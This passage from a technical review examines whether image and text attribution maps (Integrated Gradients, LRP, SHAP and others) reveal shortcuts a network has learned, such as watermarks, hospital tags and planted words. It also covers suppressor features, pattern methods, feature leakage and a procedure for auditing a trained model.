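| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Raw image | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The watermark covers 12% of the pixels, but Integrated Gradients assigns it about 23% of all absolute attribution in the confounded setting, 21% in the balanced setting and 30% in the no-watermark setting. In images without the mark, the same area has an RIW between 1.03 and 1.20 for this method. Marked dog photographs score slightly lower than marked cat photographs, but for both animals and all five methods, the mark scores highest for networks that never saw it in training and lowest for those that saw it equally often in both classes.

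Each of the five methods has a score that varies across the three columns, unlike the two controls, so their maps depend on training. But this dependence would mislead someone looking for shortcuts. For example, an auditor might compute LRP-αβ maps for marked cats and reject any network with an RIW above 2.5. On these averages, the auditor would reject the networks that never saw a watermark and accept the ones that use it to predict the class.

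The high scores in the no-watermark setting may still be accurate. Those networks' AUROC fell when marks appeared in the test photographs, so the unfamiliar mark did affect their output, although they can't have learned it as a shortcut.

The confounded networks score higher than the balanced ones, by 0.17 with Integrated Gradients. About half of that gap remains when the test photographs have no mark (1.11 against 1.03). This remaining difference need not mean that the confounded networks use the mark's absence, because the no-watermark networks score even higher on the same unmarked area (1.17) and had nothing to learn from a missing mark. Clark and colleagues calculate that whether training was confounded or balanced explains at most 3% of the variation in RIW, while the presence of the mark in the test photograph explains 45% to 67%.

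The scores in the table come from one of the five data splits and are averaged over five networks per setting. The published standard errors, at most 0.028, therefore measure variation between photographs and give little information about variation between networks.

Clark and colleagues also looked for the dominant pattern in each set of maps using singular value decomposition, which splits a collection of images into components and ranks them by how much of the variation between images each accounts for. For every method and setting, the watermark was clearly visible in the first component of the maps for 1,440 marked photographs, but it was also visible in the first component of the photographs themselves. This is weaker evidence than the RIW scores because the mark is always in the same place while the animals' positions vary, so the mark would probably dominate anyway.

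Putting the mark in a random position gave similar results. This is another problem for the informativeness explanation, which predicts a larger difference between marked and unmarked photographs when the position varies.

### The same photographs with inverted colours

The watermark is both bright and sharp-edged. To separate these properties, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values. Inversion doesn't change the edge filter's output, but it gives the watermark's pixels low values instead of high ones.

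| Map | RIW with the mark, compared with the same photograph without it |
|---|---|
| Raw image | lower |
| Edge filter | higher |
| Deconvolution | higher in all three settings |
| LRP-αβ | higher in the confounded and no-watermark settings; unclear in the balanced setting |
| LRP-ε | lower in all three settings |
| Gradient SHAP | lower in all three settings |
| Integrated Gradients | lower in the confounded and balanced settings, no visible change in the no-watermark setting |

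These results appear as histograms, without a table of means. The LRP-αβ entry is unclear because the paper's results section reports an increase in all three settings, while its discussion mentions only the confounded and no-watermark settings.

For three of the five methods, changing how the computer stores brightness reversed the effect of the mark. We would expect this from methods that multiply by the pixel value and use a baseline of zero. Deconvolution does neither, and its scores still rise with the mark. But LRP-αβ uses products with the input, so multiplication can't be the whole explanation.

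Clark and colleagues conclude that importance is most strongly related to raw intensity, but this applies only to those three methods. "Salience" is a slightly misleading name for this effect, because the mark stands out just as much in the inverted version, and a method that responded to how much it stands out would have scored it highly both times. Repeating the experiment with a black baseline in both codings would show how much of the reversal comes from the baseline.

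### Lightness

The lightness study uses a score called RIL, which is 1 when the lightness channel gets a third of the attribution. Darkening and lightening both reveal the class in the confounded training data. If the informativeness explanation is right, both should therefore raise the importance of lightness for the confounded networks but not for the other networks.

By contrast, the RIL of a map that copied pixel values would change with the picture's lightness. If hue and saturation both average 0.3, it would be 1.36 at normal lightness, 1.07 when the picture is darkened and 1.58 when it is lightened.

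With four of the five methods (Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and both versions of LRP), RIL followed the pixel values, falling for darkened pictures and rising for lightened ones in every training setting. For a confounded network, darkening is almost certain evidence of an animal, yet these methods give lightness less importance in a darkened picture than in a normal one, where it doesn't indicate the class.

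Deconvolution was the exception. Its scores did not noticeably change with lightness in the balanced and baseline settings. In the confounded setting, they were slightly but significantly higher for both darkened and lightened pictures, as the informativeness explanation predicts. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this as the desired behaviour. Deconvolution did not behave this way with the watermark, where its scores for marked cats were almost the same in the confounded and balanced settings (1.38 and 1.36).

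The other methods responded slightly to training. Clark and colleagues report that the scores for darkened, normal and lightened pictures were further apart in the confounded setting than in the other two, especially with LRP-αβ.

### Which explanations survive

None of the first three explanations can account for the watermark results alone. Informativeness wrongly predicts low scores in the balanced setting, and suppression wrongly predicts higher scores there than in the no-watermark setting. Novelty correctly predicts which networks score highest, but it also predicts low scores for networks that saw thousands of marks in training, when their scores were in fact well above 1. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience is the main driver, but they do not completely dismiss informativeness and novelty.

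A mixture of explanations fits the numbers best. With Integrated Gradients, adding the mark to a cat photograph raises RIW by 0.69 for the balanced networks, 0.78 for the confounded ones and 1.27 for those trained without it. Most of the effect is therefore present even in the balanced networks, for which the mark is familiar but carries no information. Novelty seems to add a good deal to the effect, while a learned association seems to add very little.

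Clark and colleagues suggest that salience may also explain some of the earlier successes of attribution methods. Brain lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue, and the important objects in Atari games contrast with a plain background. A method that highlights whatever stands out would seem to work well on both.

The study has several limits:

- It tested one small type of network, with three convolutional layers and two or three fully connected ones, so the results may differ for larger, pretrained networks or for transformers.
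- It used default settings for every attribution method. Clark and colleagues argue that tuning a method to highlight known class features requires knowing the answer in advance. This is a fair objection to some kinds of tuning, but a user can replace the zero baseline with the average training image without knowing anything about the shortcut.
- It did not vary the mark's contrast. The case for salience rests on the comparison between settings, the two control maps and the inverted colours.
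- It did not control the core features, so the animals may have received as much attribution as the mark in some pictures.

No published reply to the study seems to have appeared so far.

### Maps that responded to a learned cue

In several other experiments, maps did highlight a cue the network had learned. Most of these experiments did not include a network trained with the same cue as uninformative noise, so they are hard to compare with the watermark results.

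Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed all the birds in their training pictures against a sky and all the dogs against a bamboo forest. A convolutional network trained on these pictures was 97% accurate on backgrounds with no animal. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare the network's attribution maps for 190 pictures with an ideal map that put all the importance on the background. SSIM is 1 for identical images and was close to 0 for a random map.

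Against the first ideal map, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, including Integrated Gradients at 0.70, LRP-ε at 0.65 and Deconvolution at 0.60. The other two, both variants of the gradient map, scored below 0.08. Against a second ideal map, which took into account each method's own scores for the empty background, all 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98. VarGrad, one of the two that had scored below 0.08, scored highest, so a high score in the second comparison may partly reflect a method's agreement with its own output.

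No network was trained with random backgrounds. A bamboo forest is also full of edges, so an edge filter might do well on the dog pictures. Zhou and colleagues criticised this dataset because a network could also succeed by looking only at the animal.

In the test with randomly labelled birds that Zhou and colleagues designed, an accurate network has to use the artificial change, such as a watermark or blur, so nearly all the attribution should fall on the altered area. They tested five methods:

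- the plain gradient;
- SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture;
- Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from activity in a late layer;
- LIME, which hides parts of the picture and fits a simple model to the changes in output;
- SHAP, which estimates Shapley values.

None of the methods consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the attribution on areas that covered 40% of the picture. That is an RIW of about 1.7, out of a maximum of 2.5 for areas of that size. The methods were often better at showing that a network relied on the presence of a watermark than on its absence.

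They also varied how much the network needed the watermark by keeping between 50% and 100% of the original labels. SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell steadily as they kept more of the original labels. The gradient map also stayed within the expected range, but only for pictures with the watermark. For the other kinds of change, neither method showed this trend.

They also varied how visible each change was, for example by enlarging the watermark's text. Only SHAP, and only on watermarks, consistently gave more attribution to more visible changes. If salience always dominated, the other methods should have shown the same trend. However, none of these image tests used the same change as uninformative noise, so they can't show how much attribution a useless watermark would have received.

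Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, looked for the cue in the training images instead of the test image. They first measured how similarly a training image and a test image would change the network's weights, using the cosine similarity of their gradients. They then calculated how sensitive this similarity is to each pixel of the training image.

In one experiment, a pretrained ResNet-18 was fine-tuned to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the corner of the sheep training pictures. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in one such test picture, which is unsurprising because the picture had no square. The map of the most influential training image, however, highlighted the square.

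They then trained networks on dogs, ships and cars from CIFAR-10, varying the share of dog pictures with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. To test for the shortcut, they added the patch to pictures of ships. As the share of patched dog pictures rose, the networks classified more patched ships as dogs, and a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels in the training images fell inside the patch.

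At least part of this trend has a simpler explanation than the map tracking the network's reliance on the patch. When more dog pictures have the patch, more of the training images selected for mapping are likely to have it too, and a bright patch may score highly whatever the network has learned. Putting the patch on equal shares of the dog, ship and car pictures would have tested this.

*Hide and Seek* similarly varied the strength of a shortcut, but checked whether attribution to the real content of the images fell as networks relied less on that content. For a good method, this attribution should correlate positively with accuracy on clean images. For one version of PCBM, which explains predictions through human-named concepts, the correlation on CelebA was −0.84. Its attribution to real content rose sharply when every training image had the shortcut, although accuracy on clean images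 had collapsed.

The closest relative of the watermark comparison is the work of Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. They wanted to find out whether image classifiers use a person's sex as a shortcut, for instance when diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Their procedure, OSCAR, uses three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on data in which sex and diagnosis are unrelated, and one trained to predict sex. It works as follows:

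1. Divide each attribution map into regions and rank the regions by average attribution.
2. Take the median rank of each region over the whole test set, separately for each network.
3. Calculate how closely the three rankings agree.

If the tested network uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the sex predictor's more than the balanced network's ranking does. Achara and colleagues tested this on brain scans, chest X-rays and photographs of faces. They report that their correlations vary with the strength of the association in the training data and are stable across random seeds.

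The balanced network serves as a noise control, because signs of sex are present in its training images but don't predict the diagnosis. The result is compatible with the watermark study, where the confounded and balanced networks also differed slightly on average. Comparing maps over a whole test set can detect a difference too small to see in a single map, but it requires training two extra networks and having some idea of which attribute to suspect.

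### Tags, stripes and blur in X-rays

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether maps could reveal a cue that the user doesn't know about. In one task, networks sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. The researchers added one of three signals to the pre-puberty group: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then compared "spurious" networks, which relied on the signal, with "normal" ones, which did not.

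The table shows how closely each method's maps matched an ideal map that highlights only the signal, for hand X-rays that contained the signal. The scores are again SSIM values.

| Method | Tag, spurious network | Tag, normal network | Blur, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

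The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, and the results for stripes were similar. But the maps also highlighted the tag for networks that ignored it. On photographs of dogs, the gradient map matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). As in the watermark study, a visible mark receives attribution whether or not the network has learned to use it.

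The low scores for blur suggest that the methods mostly miss a cue that is hard to see. However, another table in the paper gives scores between 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, which makes the evidence less clear.

Adebayo and colleagues next considered a user who has only pictures without the signal. For the tag, they compared the two networks' maps of ordinary hand X-rays. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so a user would probably notice nothing wrong. For the other methods it was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. They may be right, because two normal networks might also produce rather different maps, but the study would need to compare two normal networks to settle the question.

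In a more direct test, 200 people saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, most of them with some kind of explanation, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier. Some participants knew about possible spurious signals and others did not. With SmoothGrad maps, the median rating for a network that relied on spurious signals was 3 in both groups. The only lower median was 2, from informed participants who used TCAV, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag".

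The 2020 study of birds and dogs had a similar outcome. Its 54 participants gave the spurious network median ratings of 2 with gradient maps, 2 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. The medians for a normal network were 4, 4 and 3, so the two networks were rated the same with Integrated Gradients.

A user therefore has to choose a picture that contains a visible shortcut and request the map for the class it predicts to find the shortcut with these maps, which requires already suspecting it. Even then, a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the maps also highlight the tag for normal networks. The normal networks are a useful control, comparable to the no-watermark setting, but the study included no networks trained with the tag as noise.

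### Planted shortcuts in text

Text allows a cleaner test in some ways, because words have no brightness or edges. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) added artificial words to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word indicated the label. In the harder versions, the label depended on whether two words appeared together or on their order.

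The experiment used two kinds of network, BERT (a pretrained transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that processes text word by word). On texts with the shortcut, both were at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data scored 50%. This is strong evidence that the networks used the planted words.

The table shows precision, the share of planted words among the highest-scoring one or two words. Each range covers three datasets.

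| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

Bastings and colleagues found that the best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM. Integrated Gradients was excellent at finding single words in the LSTM but often missed them in BERT. Replacing the zero baseline with BERT's "mask" token usually helped. These results are a good reason not to generalise from one small image network with default settings, although Bastings and colleagues also based each result on only one training run.

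As a partial noise control for the two-word shortcuts, they also added one of the words to some of the original texts without changing the label. This kept the networks from treating every text with an artificial word as a special case. But the precision scores cover only texts with the full shortcut, so they don't measure how much attribution the same word gets when it is useless.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tested classifiers that take an image and a text. Its method, counterfactual modality attribution, divides the credit for a prediction between the two. Adding a marker to the image as a shortcut raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%, and adding a line of text that began with "Site:" raised the text's share from 41.2% to 72.9%. The method flagged all of the image shortcuts and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

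The results are impressive, but the test groups had at most 15 inputs each, and the false-alarm test used inputs without any shortcut. A harder test would use a classifier trained on data in which the marker appeared equally often with every label. If that classifier's image share also rose sharply when the marker appeared, the method would have the same problem as the watermark maps.

Zhou and colleagues put a cue and matching noise in the same text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed the articles in one half of each review to "the" if the review was labelled positive and "a" if it was labelled negative. In the other half, they changed each article to "a" or "the" at random. They trained an LSTM with an attention layer, whose weights many people read as a measure of importance, and it learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy.

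When the cue was in the first half, the informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average over 11 training runs, and the random ones received 5.9%. The share for the informative articles varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. When the cue was in the second half, the informative articles received 12.0% and the random ones about 12.6%, even though the networks could predict the label only from the informative ones.

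## Why uninformative features receive attribution, and how to identify a learned cue

A feature can be independent of the label and still be essential for a correct prediction. Some of the attribution on uninformative marks may therefore describe the network accurately, and a better baseline or colour coding would not remove it. To identify a learned cue, we need to check two things that an attribution map does not separate: whether the feature is associated with the label, and whether it moves the output in the direction that this association predicts.

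### A suppressor with full weight

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature is the label plus noise, and the other is the same noise on its own:

x₁ = y + η and x₂ = η.

With a translucent watermark, x₁ could stand for a pixel on the dog's ear, and x₂ for a pixel where the mark covers plain background and so shows how opaque the mark is. (A real watermark rescales pixels instead of adding to them, but the principle is the same.)

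A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If we substitute the two definitions, the mean squared error becomes

(1 − w₁)² + (w₁ + w₂)²σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The error is zero only if w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The best model is therefore x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly, and x₂ has as much weight as x₁ although it is pure noise. With σ = 1, a model that uses only x₁ is 84% accurate, a model that uses only x₂ is 50% accurate, and a model that uses both makes no mistakes.

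Gradient descent learns a suppressor later than a predictive cue. If both weights start at zero, the first step increases w₁ but leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is uncorrelated with the label. Once w₁ has grown, the noise in x₁ causes errors, and gradient descent makes w₂ negative to cancel them.

The earlier example of age and blood pressure has this structure, with age as x₂. Wilming and colleagues warn in their benchmark paper that a clinician who sees a large weight on such a feature could wrongly conclude that the feature affects the risk of disease.

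The two noises need not be identical. In their theoretical paper, Wilming and colleagues let the noise in x₁ and x₂ have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The optimal weights are then

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α × c × s₁/s₂,

where α only scales the weights so that their squares add up to 1. With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative feature has slightly more weight than the informative one. Using it raises the accuracy from 87% to 97%. If c is zero, there is no shared noise to remove and w₂ is zero too. Keeping only the highest-scoring features is no solution, since w₂ can be more than twice as large as w₁.

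### Which methods give the suppressor a score

The table shows what several methods give for the simple example with y = 1, η = 0.5 and σ = 1, so that x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5.

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| LRP-ε, tiny ε | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Shapley values, marginal | 1.5 | −0.5 |
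| Shapley values, conditional | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Linear pattern | 1 | 0 |

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the examples and measures how much the squared error rises. Marginal Shapley values leave a feature out by averaging over its values in the whole dataset, while conditional Shapley values average only over values that occur together with those of the features kept. Conditional Shapley values give x₂ a small positive score because x₂ adds a little certainty once x₁ is known.

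Wilming and colleagues derive general formulas and find the same division. The gradient, LIME, permutation importance, Integrated Gradients, counterfactual explanations and both Shapley versions all give the suppressor a non-zero score. So does Deconvolution, which reduces to the gradient for a linear model. Their printed formula for Integrated Gradients differs from the linear model's actual result, weight times distance from the baseline, but both give the suppressor a non-zero score. The linear pattern and a few methods based on the model's average output at each value of a feature give the suppressor exactly zero.

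The methods that give uninformative features zero attribution all use the statistics of the training data, while most of the others use only the model. Using the data is not enough, however, because conditional Shapley values also use it and can still give these features nonzero attribution.

### How pattern methods work

The linear pattern scores a feature by the covariance between its values and the model's output, over the whole dataset. In the example the output is y, and x₂ is unrelated to y, so its score is zero. With the general weights, two contributions cancel:

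Cov(x₂, output) = αcs₁s₂ − αcs₁s₂ = 0.

A weight describes how to extract the label from the features, whereas a pattern describes how the features vary with the extracted label.

Neural networks need an extension, because one set of weights no longer describes the whole model. PatternNet estimates a pattern for each unit in the network and passes the patterns backwards in place of the weights. PatternLocal, which *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) introduces, works on one input at a time:

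1. Fit a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near the input, as LIME does.
2. Collect data from around the input and give closer examples more weight.
3. Use regression to find how the features in that data vary with the linear model's output, and take the results as the scores.

The method uses a small number of simplified features because a regression on thousands of pixels would need far more nearby data than is available.

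### Benchmarks with known answers

Wilming and colleagues' benchmark uses artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal appears in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the class appears in the upper left and upper right, so the upper right corner is useful only for removing the distractor from the upper left. They generated 100 datasets, trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each, and used AUROC to measure how well each attribution method ranked the class-related pixels above the others.

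When the signal was strong enough for nearly perfect classification, LIME and the permutation methods scored only about 0.6, SHAP and LRP did moderately well, and the pattern methods came close to 1. LRP and the permutation methods gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which has no class information, than to the lower left corner, which has only class information. These scores depend on how a correct answer is defined. A method that reported every pixel's weight perfectly would score lower for including the upper right corner, even though the classifier uses it.

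In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the test to non-linear problems. They generated 64 × 64-pixel images containing T- and L-shaped figures on three kinds of background: independent noise, smoothed noise and real photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a background pixel beside a shape contains information about the noise on the shape and can act as a suppressor. They tested 16 attribution methods on three types of model.

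The attribution maps were mostly worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise. In two of the four tasks, a simple edge filter outperformed nearly every method on the smoothed backgrounds. Suppression is a plausible reason, but the comparison does not isolate its effect because the strength of the shapes also differed. For example, in the task where the shape multiplies the background, the shape's strength was 0.64 on independent noise and 0.04 on smoothed noise.

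PatternNet did well on the linear task but poorly on most of the non-linear ones, especially when the shapes moved around. Two networks could also solve the same task but have very different attribution maps, which matters when choosing between models.

### Feature leakage

An uninformative area can also receive attribution because informative features appear there in other images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, call this feature leakage and built a dataset, BlockMNIST, to show it. Each image has a signal block and a null block, stacked vertically in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the null block contains a square with two diagonals, which is the same for both classes.

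The gradients of a normally trained ResNet-18 and of a fully connected network highlighted both the digit block and the null block. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients highlighted the digit but not the null block. So the null block received attribution because the digit appeared in that position in other training images.

A linear model shows why. Suppose an image has two positions. One holds the signal, +1 or −1, and the other holds a null patch that is always 0.5. The model

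output = top + bottom − 0.5

gives the right answer wherever the signal is. Its gradient is 1 at both positions in every image, so a gradient map cannot show which position holds the signal in this one. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the signal a score of +1 or −1, but it also gives the patch 0.5.

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of BlockMNIST, for networks with one hidden layer and unlimited width. In this setting, the gradients of normally trained networks do not single out the part of the image that holds the signal. The gradient still measures sensitivity correctly, since changing the null block into a digit would change the output, but most viewers take a map to show which part of the image the network used.

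To test gradients on real photographs, they ranked each image's pixels by gradient, then trained one new network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones. If the gradients point to useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate. Normally trained networks passed this test on some datasets and failed badly on others. Networks trained adversarially, on images altered slightly to cause mistakes, passed consistently, and on BlockMNIST their gradients highlighted only the digit. This is of limited use for checking an existing network, because adversarial training produces a different one.

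In the cat and dog photographs, leakage would put attribution wherever ears and muzzles often appear, which may include the area near the top where the fixed-position watermark sits. This would happen with or without the watermark, so leakage does not easily explain why adding the watermark raised the scores. If the watermark's position is random, leakage could spread the attribution for a learned watermark over all the places where watermarks appeared in training, making the cue harder to see.

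### What a map should show

Researchers disagree about whether attributing importance to a suppressor is a mistake. Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature significant importance only if the feature is associated with the label. They argue that attribution maps need this property to serve their usual purposes. A doctor checking a diagnosis against medical knowledge, a scientist looking for new risk factors and an auditor looking for confounders all assume that a highlighted feature is related to the outcome.

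In their hiring example, a protected attribute such as sex can receive a high attribution score for either of two reasons. The model may rely on the attribute because it predicts job performance in the training data, or it may use the attribute to remove sex differences from other features, so that its output no longer depends on sex.

Haufe and colleagues also object to the standard way to check attribution methods, which is to remove a highlighted feature and see whether performance drops. Removing a suppressor makes the model worse, so a suppressor's high attribution score would pass the check.

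The opposing view is that a map should describe the model's function. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. In the example x₁ − x₂, raising x₂ alone lowers the output, so on this view x₂'s score is correct.

Janzing and colleagues worry about attribution methods that give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. Their example is the function f = x₁ with two features that are always equal, either both 0 or both 1. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional Shapley values divide this difference equally, giving 0.25 to each feature, although the function does not use x₂. They recommend marginal Shapley values because these give 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

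*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts Aas, Jullum and Løland's objection that the marginal version evaluates the model at points where no data ever lie. In the watermark case, it would combine the mark from one photograph with the uncovered ear from another, and we may learn little about how a network treats normal pictures from its output for such a picture.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general, and that the choice depends on which of the two the user wants. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the matter as controversial. Choosing "true to the data" would not satisfy Haufe and colleagues, because conditional Shapley values also give the suppressor a score.

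The association requirement also has a weakness, because it considers one feature at a time. In one of the XAI-TRIS tasks, every image contains both shapes, each of which can be bright or dark, and the class depends on whether the two match. Any single pixel of a shape is bright in half of the images of each class, so on its own it is independent of the label. The benchmark sensibly counts these pixels as important, but they would not qualify under a strict reading of the requirement.

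For a watermark, marginal Shapley values represent the view that a map should describe the function, and the linear pattern represents the association view.

| Role of the mark | Marginal Shapley values | Linear pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the class, and the network uses it as a cue | score | score |
| Uninformative, and the network uses it only to clean the image | score | no score |
| Predicts the class, but the network ignores it | no score | score |
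| Uninformative, and the network ignores it | no score | no score |

A pattern map scores each feature by its covariance with the network's output. Suppose a network classifies every animal correctly from the animal alone, and outputs +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. Half of the photographs show dogs, and the mark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. If we code the mark as 1 when present and 0 when absent, its covariance with the output is 0.3, so a pattern map would highlight it although the network never uses it.

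When looking for shortcuts, a map of the function cannot distinguish a cue from a suppressor, while a map of associations can also highlight marks that the network ignores. Using both maps narrows the possibilities, but both could still give a score to a mark that the network does not use as a cue. For example, the mark might happen to appear with dogs, while the network uses it only to clean up the pixels under it.

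### A procedure for one trained model

The watermark study could compare networks from three training settings, but most people have one trained network and a suspicious mark. They can still test for a learned cue if they have the training data and can edit pictures:

1. Count how often the mark appears with each label in the training data.
2. Insert the mark into photographs without it, remove it from photographs that have it, and swap it for a different mark of similar size and contrast. Record how the output score changes.
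3. Measure performance on a test set in which the mark appears equally often with each label.
4. Compare the mark's attribution score with the scores of planted marks that have no relation to the label.

The count is quick. Across 6,720 photographs, the correlation between an uninformative mark and the label would rarely exceed 0.03 in either direction, so even a weak cue is easy to notice.

The edits show whether the mark matters to this network. Recording the output score is better than counting changed predictions, because a weak cue can shift the score without changing the prediction. Adding a learned cue for "dog" should raise the dog score for images of both cats and dogs, whereas a mark that only hides part of the animal should make the network less certain about both. Swapping in a different mark controls for novelty and obstruction.

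If editing is impractical, researchers can compare the network's average output for marked and unmarked photographs of the same class, such as dogs. A network that ignores the mark should score the two groups about equally. This is weaker evidence than an edit, because the photographer who adds the mark may also use better lighting, which could change the score.

The balanced test shows how much the reliance costs, as it did for the confounded watermark networks.

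Comparing attribution scores is the least reliable step. Marks planted at test time are new to the network, and in the watermark study new marks received more attribution than learned ones. A learned cue could therefore score lower than planted noise. A fairer comparison uses a feature of the training photographs that is unrelated to the class, such as a date stamp or a border. Even then, a similar score means only that the map provides no evidence of a learned cue, not that there isn't one.

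The count and the edits together have four possible outcomes:

| Mark goes with the label | Inserting the mark changes the output | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, towards the associated class | Learned cue |
| Yes | No | The network does not use the association |
| No | Yes | Imperfect suppression, obstruction or novelty |
| No | No | The network ignores the mark or cancels it out |

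A mark that correlates with a label and moves the output toward that label fits the pattern of a learned shortcut, and a drop in performance on the balanced test should confirm it. If the output moves away from the associated class, or moves just as far when a different mark is swapped in, the effect is more likely due to novelty or obstruction. Whether to correct the network depends on whether the association between mark and label will last.

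**The mark correlates with the label, but editing it does not change the output.** The network could have learned the shortcut but apparently didn't, like the pretrained network in the horse case. A high attribution score on the mark is then no reason to reject the network. The balanced test is still useful because the network may rely on something else that accompanies the mark and was left in place by the edit, such as the photographer's usual background. To detect this, the test set needs not only edited photographs but also real ones in which neither the mark nor anything that accompanies it predicts the label.

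**The mark is independent of the label but changes the output.** The mark affects the network's decisions even though the network has learned no class association from it. If the mark was never in the training data, the obvious explanation is that it is unfamiliar. If it was common there, the network may be correcting for it incompletely, or the mark may be hiding features the network uses. Comparing photographs where the mark covers the animal with photographs where it covers only background helps to distinguish these explanations, since a mark on the background hides nothing important.

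**The mark is independent of the label and does not change the output.** The network may ignore the mark or cancel it out exactly. In the example, a more opaque mark raises x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, so x₁ − x₂ stays the same. Haufe and colleagues describe a similar model, whose output is independent of a feature even though that feature has a large weight. They use it to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

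An unrealistic edit can distinguish the two possibilities. If we raise x₂ by 0.5 and leave x₁ alone, the output falls by 0.5. With a translucent watermark, we could change the opacity only where the mark covers the background. A network that estimates the opacity from that area would then correct the ear too much or too little, while the output of a network that ignores the mark would not change. The distinction does not matter for most audits, because neither network has learned a shortcut.

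### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

The procedure starts with a suspected mark. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tests Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) as a way to find one. Lapuschkin and colleagues had applied this clustering method to the horse maps. SpRAy computes attribution maps for many images, links the most similar maps, and uses these links to place similar maps close together in a plot. Each cluster may correspond to a different strategy, such as looking at the mouth or looking at the watermark.

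They deliberately made the task hard. Most of their datasets had only 800 training and 200 validation images, and in the symmetric versions the cue agreed with the label in 98% of images. In one dataset, every photograph of a face had a watermark, usually opaque if the person was smiling and faint if not. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on each dataset. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

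| Task | Cue | Validation data | Balanced test | Worst group in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Background brightness | 97.5 | 51.1 | 1.8 |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of the watermark | 94.0 | 51.3 | 7.3 |
| Cancer in tissue images | Hospital's colour tint | 99.0 | 55.3 | 9.2 |

The groups are the four combinations of label and cue. All three networks seem excellent on validation data with the same association, but are barely better than guessing on balanced data. This strongly supports the balanced test, which doesn't require an attribution map but does require knowing which feature to balance.

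SpRAy could supply that knowledge only in easy cases. For background brightness, its clusters identified the exceptions to the association almost perfectly. For the watermark, 10 non-smiling faces had an opaque mark. SpRAy assigned 30 images to this group, but only 6 belonged there. When the cue for blond hair was the person's sex, Delzer and Bender obtained no usable clusters.

Even the successes depended on prior knowledge of the cue. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand on plots, after trying many settings and network layers. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could repeat this. The clarity of the individual maps was also a poor guide, since maps that looked good to a person sometimes produced useless clusters, and vice versa.

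SpRAy did find some patterns that nobody had planned. In the tissue task, it grouped images with a black bar along one part, all of which happened to be in one class. In the hair task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender suspect that the background had become correlated with the label by chance. They may be right, but a conspicuous background could form a cluster even if the network did not use it. Counting the labels in each cluster and editing the backgrounds would settle the question.

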